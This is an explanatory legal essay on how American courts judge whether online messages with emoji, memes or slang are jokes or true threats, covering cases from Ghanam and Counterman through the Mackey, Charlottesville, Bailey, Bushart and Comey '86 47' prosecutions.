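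A Michigan appeals court gave an emoticon even more weight in *Ghanam v. Does* (2014). A city worker sued over anonymous online comments, one of which allegedly accused him of corruption and ended in ":P". The court held that the emoticon made it "patently clear that the commenter was making a joke" (also quoted in Parker, *Joke or Threat?*). This mattered because a commenter is liable for defamation only if a reasonable reader would take the comment as a statement of fact. The ruling is weaker support for a defendant who adds ":P" to a threat, because a reader may see that the sender is laughing and still be afraid of him.

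In January 2015 Osiris Aristy, a 17-year-old in New York City, posted a Facebook message that seemed to suggest violence against the police, followed by emoji of a police officer and three guns. Police arrested him three days later on a charge of making a terrorist threat, according to the ABA Journal's *What's the evidentiary standard for emojis?*. Within a month a grand jury, the citizens who decide whether a serious charge should go forward, declined to indict him, and the charge was dropped. Grand juries do not explain their decisions, so nobody can cite this one as a ruling on what a gun emoji means. But a grand jury mostly hears the prosecution's side and needs far less proof than a trial jury, so its refusal suggests that the case was weak.

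### What separated the outcomes

The surrounding words seem to have mattered more than the symbols. L.F. named a place, a person and a way of getting a gun, and a laughing face does not make those details less specific. The Washington girl's texts were savage, but the court thought they sounded like a teenager angry with her mother. A federal appeals court in New York took the same approach in *United States v. Dennis* (2025), upholding two convictions for threats and reversing a third. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Uses Context to Draw Line on "True Threats" Evidence* explains that the judges considered the context of each statement rather than looking for "magic" words.

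Repetition can help either side, so a court needs to know whether someone is repeating a style or developing a plan. L.F.'s tweets became more specific over several hours, which made it harder to believe they were jokes. The Washington girl had repeatedly used the same exaggerated style with the same friend, and nothing had come of it, so her messages were more plausibly jokes.

The relationship between sender and reader can make even harmless words alarming. Counterman asked the singer whether she would like anything from the store. The question would be considerate from a husband, but Counterman was a stranger she had repeatedly blocked. Adding an emoji would not have made the message less alarming, and a heart would probably have made it worse.

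L.F. and the Washington girl also had different audiences. L.F.'s tweets were public, and the people she wrote about could read them. The Washington girl texted two friends privately, and the court disregarded her mother's fear because the mother was never meant to see the texts. This is fair to the sender, who cannot explain herself to a reader she does not expect, but it is less helpful to a parent who has read such a message and has to decide whether to take precautions.

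Courts also look at how recipients reacted, though reactions can be hard to interpret. In *State v. Kohonen*, another Washington case, a high school student tweeted about murder and a schoolmate, who testified that she felt angry and embarrassed but not frightened. *High Schooler's "Murder" Tweet Isn't "Cyberstalking"* (2016), also on Goldman's blog, recounts that the appeals court overturned the finding of cyberstalking. In *State v. DRC*, neither friend testified. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Washington Court Says First Amendment Protects Teen's Emoji-Laden Rant About Her Mother* (2020), the judges said that testimony would have helped them interpret the emoji and that they had only their own impressions of the texts. They relied instead on Joshua's "lol", another informal signal, which people also type when they are uncomfortable.

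### Does a laughing emoji show a lack of intent?

Since *Counterman*, a defendant who relies on a laughing emoji needs an argument with several steps:

1. The sender chose to put a laughing emoji in the message.
2. People use that emoji to mark what they write as a joke.
3. The sender therefore meant the message as a joke.
4. Someone who means a joke expects the reader to recognise it.
5. The sender was therefore not aware of a substantial risk that the reader would feel threatened, and so was not reckless.

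An emoji can be weak evidence of the sender's state of mind because using it may be little more than a habit. Someone who puts laughing faces in most of her messages, including serious ones, reveals little by adding one more. If a sender's other messages show that she uses the emoji only when she is joking, it is good evidence of a joke.

People also laugh at their victims. In a North Carolina robbery and assault case that Holbrook cites, the evidence included a Facebook post aimed at the victim that boasted about the assault, with five crying-with-laughter emoji. In a Delaware sexual harassment case between two business partners, the judge thought the man's smiley suggested he was "amused by yet another opportunity to harass" the woman. The laughter may have been sincere in both cases, and it made the conduct worse.

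A sender who wants to frighten someone and deny it later can easily add a laughing emoji, and the victim may be frightened anyway. If courts ignored laughing emoji for this reason, honest jokers would lose the simplest way they have of marking a joke. Courts can instead check whether the rest of the sender's behaviour fits the claim that the message was a joke, since a person who learns that a joke has frightened someone usually apologises or stops.

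The weakest step may be the assumption that a joker expects the reader to recognise the joke. In *In re A.G.* (2020), a California student posted a photo of a realistic replica gun to about 60 Snapchat friends, with a caption that told everybody to go to school the next day and added "I'm taking gum". He testified that it was a joke. But he had told a detective that he "likes to see reaction in people", according to LCW's *Court Upholds Conviction of Student Who Made Social Media Post*. A joke meant to alarm people works only if they take it seriously. The court did not believe him and gave him six months' probation.

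Prosecutors can also try to use an emoji or "jk" as evidence of recklessness, because someone who adds one to a violent sentence has apparently noticed that the sentence could frighten people. But recklessness means disregarding a risk, and a sender who adds a laughing face so that nobody will be frightened is trying to reduce the risk. Whether he was reckless depends on whether he really thought the emoji would be enough. He might reasonably think so when writing to a friend who has laughed at similar jokes before. That is harder to believe when hundreds of strangers can see the post, or when someone has already told him to stop.

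A laughing emoji is some evidence that a message was a joke, but how much depends on what else the court knows. The law review article *#I🔫U* argues that appeal judges should assess context and intent in threat cases themselves rather than simply defer to the jury. That would protect senders whose slang or humour a local jury does not share, though appeal judges may not share it either.

### One message in seven versions

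Suppose a student texts "You're dead tomorrow". The table shows how an American court would probably answer the two questions if the emoji, the audience or what the student knows were different.

| Version | Would a reasonable reader take it as a threat? | Was the sender reckless? |
|---|---|---|
| To a friend who has just beaten him at a video game, with a laughing emoji | Almost certainly not | No need to decide |
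| To the same friend, with no emoji | Probably not, because the game explains the words | No need to decide |
| To the same friend, with a pistol emoji | Probably not, for the same reason | No need to decide |
| On a public account with 500 followers, with a laughing emoji and no mention of the game | Possibly, if readers think he means one of them | Only if he realised that strangers might take it seriously |
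| To a classmate he fought with that morning, with a laughing emoji | Quite possibly | Only if he realised that the classmate might take it seriously |
| To the same classmate, who told him last week that such texts are frightening | Quite possibly | Very probably |
| To the same classmate, after a mutual friend wrongly told him that the classmate now finds the fight funny | Quite possibly | Probably not |

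In the messages to the friend, the emoji makes almost no difference because the game already makes the meaning clear. It matters more in the public post and in the text sent after the fight, where a reader has doubts about the meaning. The last two versions look identical on the classmate's phone, but probably only one sender would be guilty. Before *Counterman*, a court using a purely objective test would have treated both senders the same.

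### Online jokes since *Counterman*

In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit applied *Counterman* in *Burger* to an online setting where almost everyone is playing a character. James Burger, an 18-year-old in Texas, used Roblox, a gaming platform where players meet as cartoon figures. In a virtual church full of characters arguing about race and religion, he allegedly said that he had guns, would "detonate what I've prepared" and would attack a Christian concert. Two other players reported him to the FBI. The trial judge dismissed the charges because Burger had spoken "as a character" among people who were role-playing and trolling (provoking others for fun). The judge also said that, as a juror, he would acquit Burger.

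The Fifth Circuit sent the case back for trial because there was a factual dispute over whether a reasonable player would have thought Burger was role-playing. The two players who had reported him could testify about this, and according to the prosecution, one of them was experienced enough to tell role-play from serious talk in that game. The court held only that speaking on Roblox does not automatically protect someone from prosecution. It did not hold that Burger had made a true threat. A cartoon avatar, like a laughing emoji, makes it more likely that a statement was a joke but does not prove it.

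The two sides also disagreed about evidence from outside the game. Burger's devices showed searches for "Lone wolf terrorists isis" and "Festivals happening near me". The trial judge had called his conduct outside Roblox irrelevant because the other players did not know about it. That reason justifies ignoring the searches when deciding how the messages read, but not when deciding what was in Burger's mind. The searches suggest that he was planning an attack. Whether he was planning one is a separate issue from both, but a jury that believed he was would be unlikely to believe that he was only playing a character.

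*Counterman* can help prosecutors as well as defendants. *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* (Birnholtz and Kugler, 2026), the first empirical study of the ruling's effects, found that it had not led to any overturned convictions in the federal courts. Federal judges had cited it as a reason to admit damaging evidence of a defendant's intent. Some state courts, by contrast, had vacated convictions because the jury instructions left out the sender's state of mind.

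A federal judge in South Carolina was more sceptical of outside evidence in August 2026. A technical college had suspended a student, Leigha Lemoine, for a year over a Snapchat message saying that someone should be "blasted". The college had combined the message with an unrelated, year-old video of her firing a gun off campus. *Student punished for 'blasted' comment wins court battle* (Piro, 2026) reports that the judge ruled that the video of lawful shooting did not turn an ambiguous message into a true threat. Piro works for the free-speech group that helped Lemoine find her lawyer. It is reasonable to treat the video differently from Burger's searches, since many people who fire guns legally never think of attacking anyone, while a search about terrorists is much closer to what Burger had been saying.

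Playful wording has not kept people from being convicted when the rest of what they said was explicit. In August 2025 Desiree Segari posted a TikTok video about people getting their guns and seeing somebody in a "MAGA hat", worn by supporters of President Trump, and added "pew pew". The phrase is a childish imitation of gunfire, much like a spoken pistol emoji. A federal jury found her guilty of making a threat, according to *Federal Jury Finds Sarasota Woman Guilty of Making Threats on TikTok*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida.

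States can also require more than the recklessness that *Counterman* requires. In September 2024 Zachary Lester sent a selfie to a private Snapchat group of about 20 people, with a caption saying that he had washed his sins away and so could "go and shoot up a preschool". Snapchat flagged the message and told the FBI, and a school a few miles away brought in extra officers. Lester said that he and his friends competed to make the most "messed up" joke. A judge convicted him and sentenced him to 545 days, but the Indiana Court of Appeals reversed the conviction, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *State appeals court reverses felony intimidation conviction for a 'disturbing' Snapchat message*. Indiana requires proof that the sender intended to put his target in fear, and there was no evidence that Lester expected anyone outside the group to see the picture. He might well have won under a recklessness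 rule too, because his friends knew about the competition and he had little reason to think that a preschool would hear of the message.

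## Memes as evidence: mockery, deception and the claim to be joking

A meme's wording is weaker evidence of what the poster was thinking than a threat a student types in his own words, joking or not. Someone who posts a meme is often passing on a picture that one stranger made and another captioned.

A meme is harder to interpret than an emoji because its meaning depends on the image, the caption and how people have used both before. Pepe, a cartoon frog, often signals racism and antisemitism on white supremacist forums but has no such meaning elsewhere, according to expert evidence quoted in the Western District of Virginia's *Sines v. Kessler* (2021). A reader who knows only one of these uses could miss a racist or antisemitic message, or mistake a teenager's joke about homework for one.

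A reader who understands a meme may still not know why someone shared it. People repost memes because they agree with them, because they want friends to laugh at how stupid the memes are, or for no particular reason. A comment such as "so true" or "look at this idiot" would help explain why, but many people don't add one.

### From a meme to an intent to deceive

On 1 and 2 November 2016, a week before the US presidential election, Douglass Mackey tweeted two images, one in English and one in Spanish, telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by texting "Hillary" to 59925. Nobody could vote by text. He also retweeted a similar image from another user. Mackey, who posted as "Ricky Vaughn", was an influential supporter of Donald Trump and called himself a "troll". In March 2023 a federal jury in New York convicted him of conspiring to injure people's right to vote, after telling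 the judge that it could not agree. He was sentenced to seven months in prison.

The statute covers only conspiracies, so prosecutors had to prove that Mackey knowingly agreed with others to trick people out of voting. Posting the images on his own would not have broken it, even if he wanted to trick people. In July 2025 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, held in *United States v. Mackey* that prosecutors had not proved such an agreement and ordered an acquittal.

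Prosecutors argued that Mackey had joined a plan made in the War Room, a private Twitter group he belonged to. Members had posted 12 messages or images there about fake voting methods, in two bursts on 29 and 30 October. But the group received more than 600 messages a day, and Mackey testified that he had muted it and never saw those posts. He had written nothing there for two weeks. The jury could disbelieve him, but that alone would not prove he had seen the posts, and prosecutors had no direct evidence that he had seen any of them.

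Having copied his images helped Mackey. Prosecutors accepted that he had downloaded them from 4chan, a public message board where similar ones had circulated for months, so he did not need the War Room to find them. The Second Circuit said that exact copies of the War Room's own images would have been some evidence of an agreement. Mackey's images used the same text number as at least one of the group's but otherwise differed in important ways.

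Prosecutors had also told the jury that the retweet was enough by itself to show a shared criminal plan. The judges disagreed, reasoning that a person might repost such an image as satire, or might believe it and want to help. The user whose post Mackey shared had not yet joined the War Room. She had added the hashtag "#MAGA", Trump's slogan, an odd choice for someone trying to convince Clinton's supporters that the offer was genuine.

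The court said there was evidence that Mackey, individually, may have intended to stop people from voting, and it did not find that he had been joking. He testified that he wanted to "rile" the media and the Clinton campaign, and that anyone would know you can't vote from home. The tweets contain evidence for both interpretations. They included "#ImWithHer", a hashtag Clinton's supporters used, but also his usual profile picture of a man in a Trump cap. About 5,000 people texted the number, and about 98% of them got an automatic reply saying that the advertisement did not come from Clinton's campaign. Prosecutors presented no evidence that his tweets had tricked anyone out of voting, but he could still have intended them to.

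The best evidence of an intent to deceive concerned people other than Mackey. War Room members discussed how to make the images "more believable" and worried that Trump's own supporters might be fooled and stay home. One member, known at the trial as Microchip, pleaded guilty and testified that he had hoped Clinton voters would see his posts and "vote incorrectly". Prosecutors had nothing comparable from Mackey. He later tweeted that he had "haphazardly" posted a meme that ended up on CNN, but by then Twitter had suspended his account and he had a reason to make the post sound casual.

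The judges assumed, without deciding, that the statute can apply to lies about how to vote, so people who plan the same images together in writing could still face prosecution.

### From joking memes to a serious plan

Private messages were also evidence in the civil trial over the Unite the Right rally, a gathering of white supremacist groups in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017. James Fields drove his car into a crowd of counter-protesters there, killing Heather Heyer and injuring others. Nine people sued Fields, the organisers and their groups for conspiring to commit racial violence. The defendants said their messages before the rally were little more than jokes in poor taste.

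One of those messages was a photo of a John Deere machine that a member of the planning chat had captioned a "multi-lane protestor digestor". According to JTA's *At the Charlottesville trial, defendants got the judge to say*, Peter Simi, a sociologist testifying for the plaintiffs, linked it to the later car attack. A defence lawyer asked whether farming equipment had injured anybody at the rally. Simi replied that people in the movement advocate violence and then say "that was just a joke".

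The lawyer's question was a fair objection to treating the picture as a plan for the attack. But the plaintiffs had to show that the organisers had agreed on violence, not that anyone planned to bring a tractor. The picture could be evidence of such an agreement only if other evidence showed that the people sharing it were serious.

C-VILLE Weekly's *Sines v. Kessler, day 14* reports that Simi and another sociologist, Kathleen Blee, had studied thousands of texts, videos and emails and 575,000 posts on Discord, the chat platform the organisers used. They concluded that white supremacist groups use "double-speak", language with one meaning for insiders and an innocent one for everyone else, and that joking is one form of it. Some defendants asked Judge Norman Moon to exclude this evidence, arguing that it would amount to telling the jury they were lying. Moon allowed it in 2021, comparing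 it to expert testimony on drug dealers' code words. The plaintiffs' lawyers had promised that the experts would not say whether any witness was lying, whether there was a conspiracy, or what any particular defendant had intended.

The experts had unusually direct evidence that some people used jokes in this way. Andrew Anglin, a defendant who founded the neo-Nazi website The Daily Stormer, wrote in a style guide for its contributors that outsiders "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not". He then called the humour a ploy and said that he really did want to kill Jews. Robert Ray, another defendant who wrote for the site, said on a podcast that joking kept opponents off balance because they could never be sure what was serious.

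But a style guide for one website does not show what everyone in a large chat group meant. Drug code is also an imperfect comparison, because the phone call makes sense only if "tickets" means drugs, whereas a violent joke makes sense whether or not the person telling it plans any violence. This makes such humour difficult for courts. Young's *Dogwhistles, Discrimination, Humour and the Law* describes how they sometimes struggle to identify discrimination in satire and irony.

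Expert testimony of this kind also risks circular reasoning. If an expert says that people in this movement use "I was joking" as cover, a defendant who says he was joking seems to confirm the theory, and one who says he was serious has confessed. Christopher Cantwell, a defendant who represented himself, asked Simi, "When is a joke a joke?" The question was reasonable, and nobody could use the expert theory to settle it for a particular message. Because the testimony was limited, the jury had to decide by looking at what else each defendant had said and done.

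In *Sines et al v. Kessler et al* (Western District of Virginia, 2022), Moon listed the tractor picture alongside a post asking whether it was legal to run over protesters blocking a road. Jason Kessler, the main organiser, had texted another defendant about raising an army for free speech and "the cracking of skulls if it comes to it". Elliott Kline, another planner, predicted "blood on some of these white polos lol". Nathan Damigo, the leader of Identity Evropa, approved shields, helmets and gloves for its members. Days after the rally, he agreed to shut down one of the group's chat servers and to remind members not to talk to the police.

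The equipment is strong evidence against the claim to be joking, since people do not normally buy shields for a joke. It does not rule out self-defence, which some defendants also claimed. On that point, Moon relied on evidence that they had planned to provoke their opponents into throwing a punch so they would have an excuse to respond with overwhelming force.

In November 2021 the jury found every defendant liable for conspiracy under Virginia law but could not agree on the federal conspiracy claims. It awarded more than $26 million, most of it in punitive damages. Moon cut the punitive damages to $350,000 because of a state cap. ABC News' *Court orders white nationalists to pay $2M more for Charlottesville* reports that an appeals court later restored more than $2 million. In *Elizabeth Sines v. Christopher Cantwell* (2025), the same court, the Fourth Circuit, rejected Cantwell's complaint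 that Simi had relied on hearsay. It did not consider how reliably an expert can tell joking used as cover from ordinary joking.

The plaintiffs only had to show that a conspiracy was more likely than not, while Mackey's prosecutors had to prove one beyond a reasonable doubt. The evidence also differed. Damigo's group had approved equipment and sent people to the rally, whereas prosecutors could not show that Mackey had even read the messages about the plan he was accused of joining.

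### From a meme to a threat

In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Waylon Bailey of Louisiana posted a mock news alert on Facebook claiming that the local sheriff's office had ordered deputies to shoot "the infected" on sight. Courthouse News quotes the full post, which ended with the hashtag "#weneedyoubradpitt", a reference to Brad Pitt's zombie film *World War Z*. The post was text rather than a captioned picture, but like a meme, it relied on readers recognising the reference to get the joke.

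Within hours, deputies arrested Bailey at his house for "terrorizing", a crime that requires an intent to cause the public sustained fear or serious disruption. By his account, as many as a dozen deputies came with guns drawn. Detective Randell Iles later testified that he had decided from the post's words alone that it was criminal. Prosecutors dropped the charge and Bailey sued. A trial judge dismissed the suit, comparing the post to falsely shouting fire in a crowded theatre.

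In *Bailey v. Iles* (2023), the Fifth Circuit revived Bailey's lawsuit and held that no reasonable officer could have found grounds to arrest him. Iles had read the comments under the post, in which a friend wrote "lol" and another person, apparently Bailey's wife, joked "I'm reporting you". Nobody had complained to the police, and Bailey had apologised and said he was joking. Police may not ignore facts that weaken their suspicion. A jury later awarded Bailey $205,000, according to the Institute for Justice (2024), a law firm that represented him in the appeal.

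The judges contrasted Bailey's post with two others. In one, a man falsely claimed to have paid someone with COVID-19 to lick everything in two named grocery stores, and members of the public complained. In the other, a Louisiana student posed for a picture beside a drawing labelled "Future School Shooter", and worried parents called the school. The court had earlier shielded the officer who arrested the student from a lawsuit, although Iles argued that this officer, too, had known about the joke. Parents' fear is a good reason to investigate, but it is poor evidence of what the student meant, especially if the parents saw the picture without knowing its context.

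Larry Bushart, a retired police officer in Tennessee, spent far longer in jail. In September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, he posted several memes in a Facebook thread about a vigil in nearby Perry County. One, made by someone else, showed Donald Trump with his comment on a January 2024 school shooting, "We have to get over it". Above the picture were the words "This seems relevant today". FIRE's *Larry Bushart v. Perry County*, a page by the free-speech group that represented him, says he was objecting to how much attention Kirk's death was getting.

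The 2024 shooting took place at Perry High School in Iowa, and the caption named the school but not the state. Perry County Sheriff Nick Weems claimed that readers could take the meme as a threat against Perry County High School in Tennessee, according to the Augusta Free Press article *Tennessee man jailed for posting anti-Trump meme settles suit against sheriff*. Police went to Bushart's home that evening. He refused to take the memes down, and shortly after 11 p.m. four officers arrested him for threatening mass violence at a school. He could not pay a $2 million bond and stayed in jail for 37 days, until a prosecutor moved to drop the charge.

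The broadcaster KION reports that, according to court records, people in the area understood the post as a threat. If so, Bushart could not argue, as Bailey did, that nobody had been alarmed. But the caption described a shooting that had already happened and quoted Trump's reaction to it. A reader who did not recognise the school could have quickly identified it by searching for the quotation. The name "Perry" also had an innocent explanation, because a stranger had made the meme and the name was already in the caption when Bushart posted it.

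Bushart's refusal to delete the posts is weak evidence that they were threats, though it looks worse than Bailey's apology. Someone who leaves a message up after learning that it has frightened people may be reckless, but under *Counterman* recklessness matters only if the message is a threat. Bushart may also have refused because he thought the police had no right to ask.

Bushart sued in December 2025, and in May 2026 the county agreed to pay him $835,000. Bloomberg Government's *Tennessee Sheriff Settles False Arrest Suit Over Kirk Post* (2026) reports that Weems and the investigator who obtained the warrant did not have to admit wrongdoing. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the arrest. News Anarchist's *Tennessee man jailed 37 days for Trump meme wins settlement after lawsuit* (2026) reports that Weems later admitted he had known the meme was about Iowa and had left this out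 when seeking the warrant. If so, whoever approved the warrant lacked the most important fact about the post.

### Mockery sent to its target

In some cases everyone can see that a meme is a joke, and the dispute is whether the sender may aim it at a particular person. In 2026 D.J. Byrnes, who runs a progressive political website in Ohio, texted state senator Jerry Cirino an altered picture of the cartoon ogre Shrek masturbating. He also sent political commentary, called Cirino "Young Mussolini" and promoted his newsletter. Cirino asked a police chief to seek criminal charges, and Byrnes spent 23 hours in jail, according to FIRE's *Ohio man jailed for texting Shrek's penis to a state senator* (2026).

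If the question is whether this was harassment, "it was a joke" hardly helps Byrnes, because people can harass someone with jokes. The picture's crudeness doesn't help Cirino much either, because American law gives wide protection to tasteless mockery of public figures, and the commentary suggests that Byrnes had a political point to make. But Cirino received the picture on his phone, whereas readers of a satirical magazine choose to open it. It would therefore matter how often Byrnes had texted him, whether Cirino had asked him to stop, and whether Byrnes carried on afterwards, none of which the picture shows.

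### Testing the claim to be joking

A court can test a claim to be joking by asking how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if the person were serious than if he were joking. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people planning violence at a rally would post a meme about running over protesters, and so would 30 of every 100 who only enjoy shocking their friends. The meme would not help the court tell the two groups apart. If 20 in 100 planners would ask a friend to help hide weapons, but only 1 in 100 jokers would, that request is 20 times as likely from a planner. Nobody has real figures for this, but the comparison helps show which evidence deserves attention.

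It also guards against deciding in advance. A detective who assumes guilt may treat a laughing comment as part of the deception, and a defence lawyer may dismiss every violent message as internet humour. Both should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. In Bailey's case, calls from frightened residents or a private message about causing panic would have counted against him, but Iles arrested him without finding either.

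Evidence from before anyone was in trouble is usually more reliable, because people had less reason to shape it. This made the War Room messages and the Daily Stormer style guide more useful than Mackey's testimony and his tweet about CNN. But people exaggerate in private messages to friends, and Kline's "lol" could mark a joke about bloodshed or pleasure at the prospect of it. What people spent, carried or tried to hide is harder to explain as humour.

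A person can also be joking and serious at once. Ray described humour as an "icebreaker" for people open to the movement's ideas, so he could have both enjoyed the jokes and meant them as recruitment. Even with proof that he found the meme funny, a court still has to decide whether he had the intent the law requires.

Sometimes the meme is the only evidence, or the other evidence fits both accounts equally well. The prosecutor or plaintiff should then lose, because they bear the burden of proof. Like Mackey's acquittal, an acquittal on that basis does not establish that the defendant was joking.

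## Proving what slang means: witnesses, dictionaries and chatbots

Nobody disputed the meaning of any word in Larry Bushart's meme. But when a charge depends on a slang term, one side has to prove what the term means, and the sender, the police and the jury may each understand it differently. Lawyers try to prove the meaning with witnesses, dictionaries, searches of old documents and, recently, chatbots. They have used nearly all of these in the case of James Comey, the former FBI director, whom the US government has charged over a photograph of seashells.

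### The seashell post

Comey says he and his wife, Patrice, found shells arranged to form "86 47" while walking on a beach in Emerald Isle, North Carolina, on 15 May 2025. They first thought it was an address. Then Patrice, a former waitress, recognised "86" as restaurant slang for taking something off the menu. The "47" matches Donald Trump, the 47th president. Comey posted a photo on Instagram with the caption "Cool shell formation on my beach walk", and some of Trump's supporters soon said he was calling for the president's murder.

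Comey deleted the photo the same day. In a second post he wrote that he had assumed the shells were a political message and "didn't realize some folks associate those numbers with violence". He told the Secret Service, which protects the president, that he had understood "86" to mean "ditch, dump, or replace". Prosecutors doubt that he found the shells by chance, but they say the post would be a threat even if he did.

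On 28 April 2026 a federal grand jury indicted James Comey on two counts, threatening the president's life and sending a threat across state lines. In July his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the indictment (Comey, *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment*, 2026). The trial was due to begin on 21 October, according to Weston's *Former FBI director's defense team asking a federal judge to dismiss seashell* (2026). *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that on 25 September Judge Louise Flanagan moved it into 2027 without having ruled on the motion. A month later, in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, Roberts (2026) thought the case "may well go to trial".

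To convict Comey, a jury would have to accept that "86" can mean "kill", that "47" means Trump, that a reasonable reader would have seen a threat, and that Comey knew this or disregarded the risk.

### Can "86" mean "kill"?

The United States' *Response in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (August 2026) cites *Cassell's Dictionary of Slang*, which records "to kill, to murder" as a sense of "86" dating from the 1970s, and a *New York Times* story from the 1991 Gulf War. Comey's lawyers concede that people have used the term this way "on isolated occasions". In his *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (September 2026), they answered that the *Times* had to explain to its readers that "86" was military jargon for killed in action.

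Both sides quote Merriam-Webster, the American dictionary publisher, on the meaning of "86". It traces the term to soda counters in the 1930s, where it meant that an item had sold out. By the 1950s it was a verb for refusing to serve a customer, and later it came to mean "get rid of". Merriam-Webster's editors mention "kill" as a recent extension but leave it out of the entry because of its "relative recency and sparseness of use". Their explanation helps both sides because it is evidence that the meaning exists and that it is rare.

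A federal court in Washington, DC, reached a similar view in June 2026 in *Accountability NOW USA v. Griess*, a civil case about a flag at a demonstration for Trump's impeachment. The court said that "86" has "no single meaning" and can sometimes mean "kill", but it did not consider the flag a true threat. Prosecutors are therefore right about that possible meaning, but it does little to support their case because the term usually means something else.

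The FBI also said in its search warrant applications that "86" was mafia slang, from taking a victim eight miles out of town and burying him six feet under. The Wikipedia entry that prosecutors cite instead traces the number to the dimensions of a grave. At least one of these stories must be wrong, but a false story about a word's origin does not show that the word lacks the claimed meaning. For example, "posh" probably does not stand for "port out, starboard home", as people often say, but it still means smart or upper-class.

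The date of a source matters more than its account of a term's origins. For the mafia claim, the warrant applications included among their sources a *Newsweek* article that was published a few hours after Comey's post and gave no authority for the claim. An article about the controversy cannot show what the term meant to people before it started. Prosecutors were more careful with Wikipedia, citing a version last changed on 27 April 2025, more than two weeks before the post.

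### The two numbers together

Nobody disputes that "47" meant Trump, but the two sides disagree about what the numbers mean together. Prosecutors define each number separately and combine the definitions. Comey's lawyers reply that a phrase can mean more than its parts. They cite an example from a Supreme Court opinion, in which a golden cup is made of gold or looks like it, while a golden boy is charming, lucky and talented.

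They also have many examples of the whole phrase. Opponents of Barack Obama, Trump (in his first term) and Joe Biden bought goods marked "86 44", "86 45" and "86 46". A former Republican official founded a campaign group called Eighty-Six Trump in 2019. In 2024 Matt Gaetz, a former Republican congressman, wrote "We've now 86'd" above the names of three party leaders who had lost their positions. Parloff (2026), in *The FBI proved Comey's innocence. The DOJ indicted anyway*, an article sharply critical of the prosecution, reports that sellers on Amazon offered more than 200,000 products marked "8645", "8646" or "8647" between January 2017 and the day of Comey's post. Amazon's records custodian said the company had received no police inquiries or complaints about them.

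This is better evidence of meaning than a dictionary entry for "86", because it concerns the actual slogan and comes from before the dispute. It doesn't rule out that one person used a familiar political slogan to make a threat, and prosecutors need that possibility. According to a *New York Times* headline that Comey's lawyers cite, Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, said that others who post "86 47" won't be charged as Comey was. That would be hard to justify if the slogan were a death threat by itself, so the case depends heavily on who posted it and when.

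### What a reasonable reader would have seen

Prosecutors argue that only a jury can weigh that context. They point to repeated attempts on Trump's life, including a July 2024 rally shooting in which a bullet hit his ear. Two Emerald Isle residents, one of whom worked for the police department, told the local police chief about Comey's post. A person whom prosecutors describe as a relative of Comey's texted his wife that "8647 is a call for violence no matter how you spin it".

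They write that an objective viewer "could read it to mean" that someone should kill Trump. But the indictment alleges that a reasonable recipient *would* interpret the post as a serious expression of intent to harm him. The difference between "could" and "would" matters with slang because many terms can be understood in several ways.

Even one reader's reaction can be hard to establish, as with the relative whom the defence calls Person-1. According to an agent's summary of a phone call, Person-1 "immediately perceived" a call to remove Trump violently. In a recorded interview a few days later, Person-1 said they had first thought of restaurant slang, then reasoned that the post must mean something worse because impeachment was not a realistic prospect. Person-1 also mentioned a podcast in which Rudy Giuliani, Trump's former lawyer, had linked "86" to mafia cases.

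The ABA Journal's *Feds relied on accounts from famed mobster, TV actress* reports that Person-1 began to see a possible call for violence only after hearing Giuliani. But Person-1 sent the text about violence on 15 May, and the podcast episode that Parloff identifies is from 20 May. The podcast may have supplied the mafia theory, but it cannot have prompted the text. Giuliani, who made his name prosecuting the mafia, said in another interview that he had not known what the shells meant "until my boys told me" and would have taken the number for a licence plate or someone's PIN.

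On the morning after the post, the Secret Service told agents to treat "8647" as possible coded threat language. It withdrew the instruction shortly after 11 that night, and a senior official wrote that agents could not be expected to document every reference. They would go back to acting when someone added threatening language or incited violence. The reversal was partly about workload, but it also suggests that the number alone was a poor sign of danger.

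Comey's lawyers also argue that "86 47" would not be a threat even if it meant "kill Trump". They say a threat has to express the speaker's own intent to commit violence, and a call for strangers to do it is at most incitement, a different crime that the indictment does not charge. They rely on *United States v. White* (2012), in which the Fourth Circuit, whose rulings bind the trial court, held that public posts calling for an activist's murder were not true threats from the man who wrote them. Prosecutors reply that *White* depended on its facts, and that other appeals courts have treated statements that a president should be killed as threats. In one case they cite, a man had urged "religious followers" to commit violence. Comey's lawyers answer that readers might have thought those followers would obey, but nobody would think that Comey controlled Instagram users.

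This objection seems the harder one for prosecutors to overcome, because more evidence about slang will not answer it. Their argument for letting a jury hear the evidence is stronger. In *Burger*, the Roblox case, the Fifth Circuit required a trial because the parties disagreed about how players would understand role-play. Comey's lawyers say his post needs no such inquiry because he was addressing the general public, which uses words in their ordinary sense. But the public also knew who Comey was, and a judge cannot learn from a dictionary how that affected the way people read it.

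### What Comey knew

*Counterman* requires proof of at least recklessness. Parloff says both charged offences require more than that, because Comey must have acted "knowingly and willfully". Comey's motion to dismiss does not address his state of mind. He makes that argument in his *Reply in Support of Motion to Suppress and for Franks Hearing* (2026), which is part of a separate dispute over warrants for his Apple and Google accounts.

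The investigators' theory was that he had learned the violent meaning while prosecuting the mafia, especially as lead prosecutor in the 1993 trial of *United States v. Gambino*. They looked for proof in several places:

| Source | When they tried it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI's case database | September 2025 | "Inconclusive results", and no way to tell whether Comey had seen any relevant file |
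| The *Gambino* case file | November 2025 | Nothing relevant |
| Transcripts of the *Gambino* trial | April 2026 | No relevant use of "86" in 36 transcripts |
| A transcript of an earlier trial of mafia leaders | Date not public | Nothing relevant |
| Two agents who had worked on *Gambino* | May 2026 | One had used "86" all his life but never understood it as "kill"; the defence says that the other did not recall that meaning either |
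| AI tools, including ChatGPT and Google's | About May 2026 | Some violent uses, which one tool described as far from the most common |
| Salvatore Gravano, a former mobster | May 2026 | He said it meant "kill" but did not recall discussing the term with Comey |

The interviews with the agents and Gravano took place after the indictment, so the grand jury could not have relied on them.

A failed search is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to succeed. If mobsters' use of "86" to mean killing appeared in one trial transcript out of 50, a search of 36 transcripts would miss it about half the time. If it appeared in one out of five, the search would miss it less than once in a thousand tries. The FBI's searches are therefore good evidence against the claim that mafia cases were full of the term, but much weaker evidence that no mobster ever used it.

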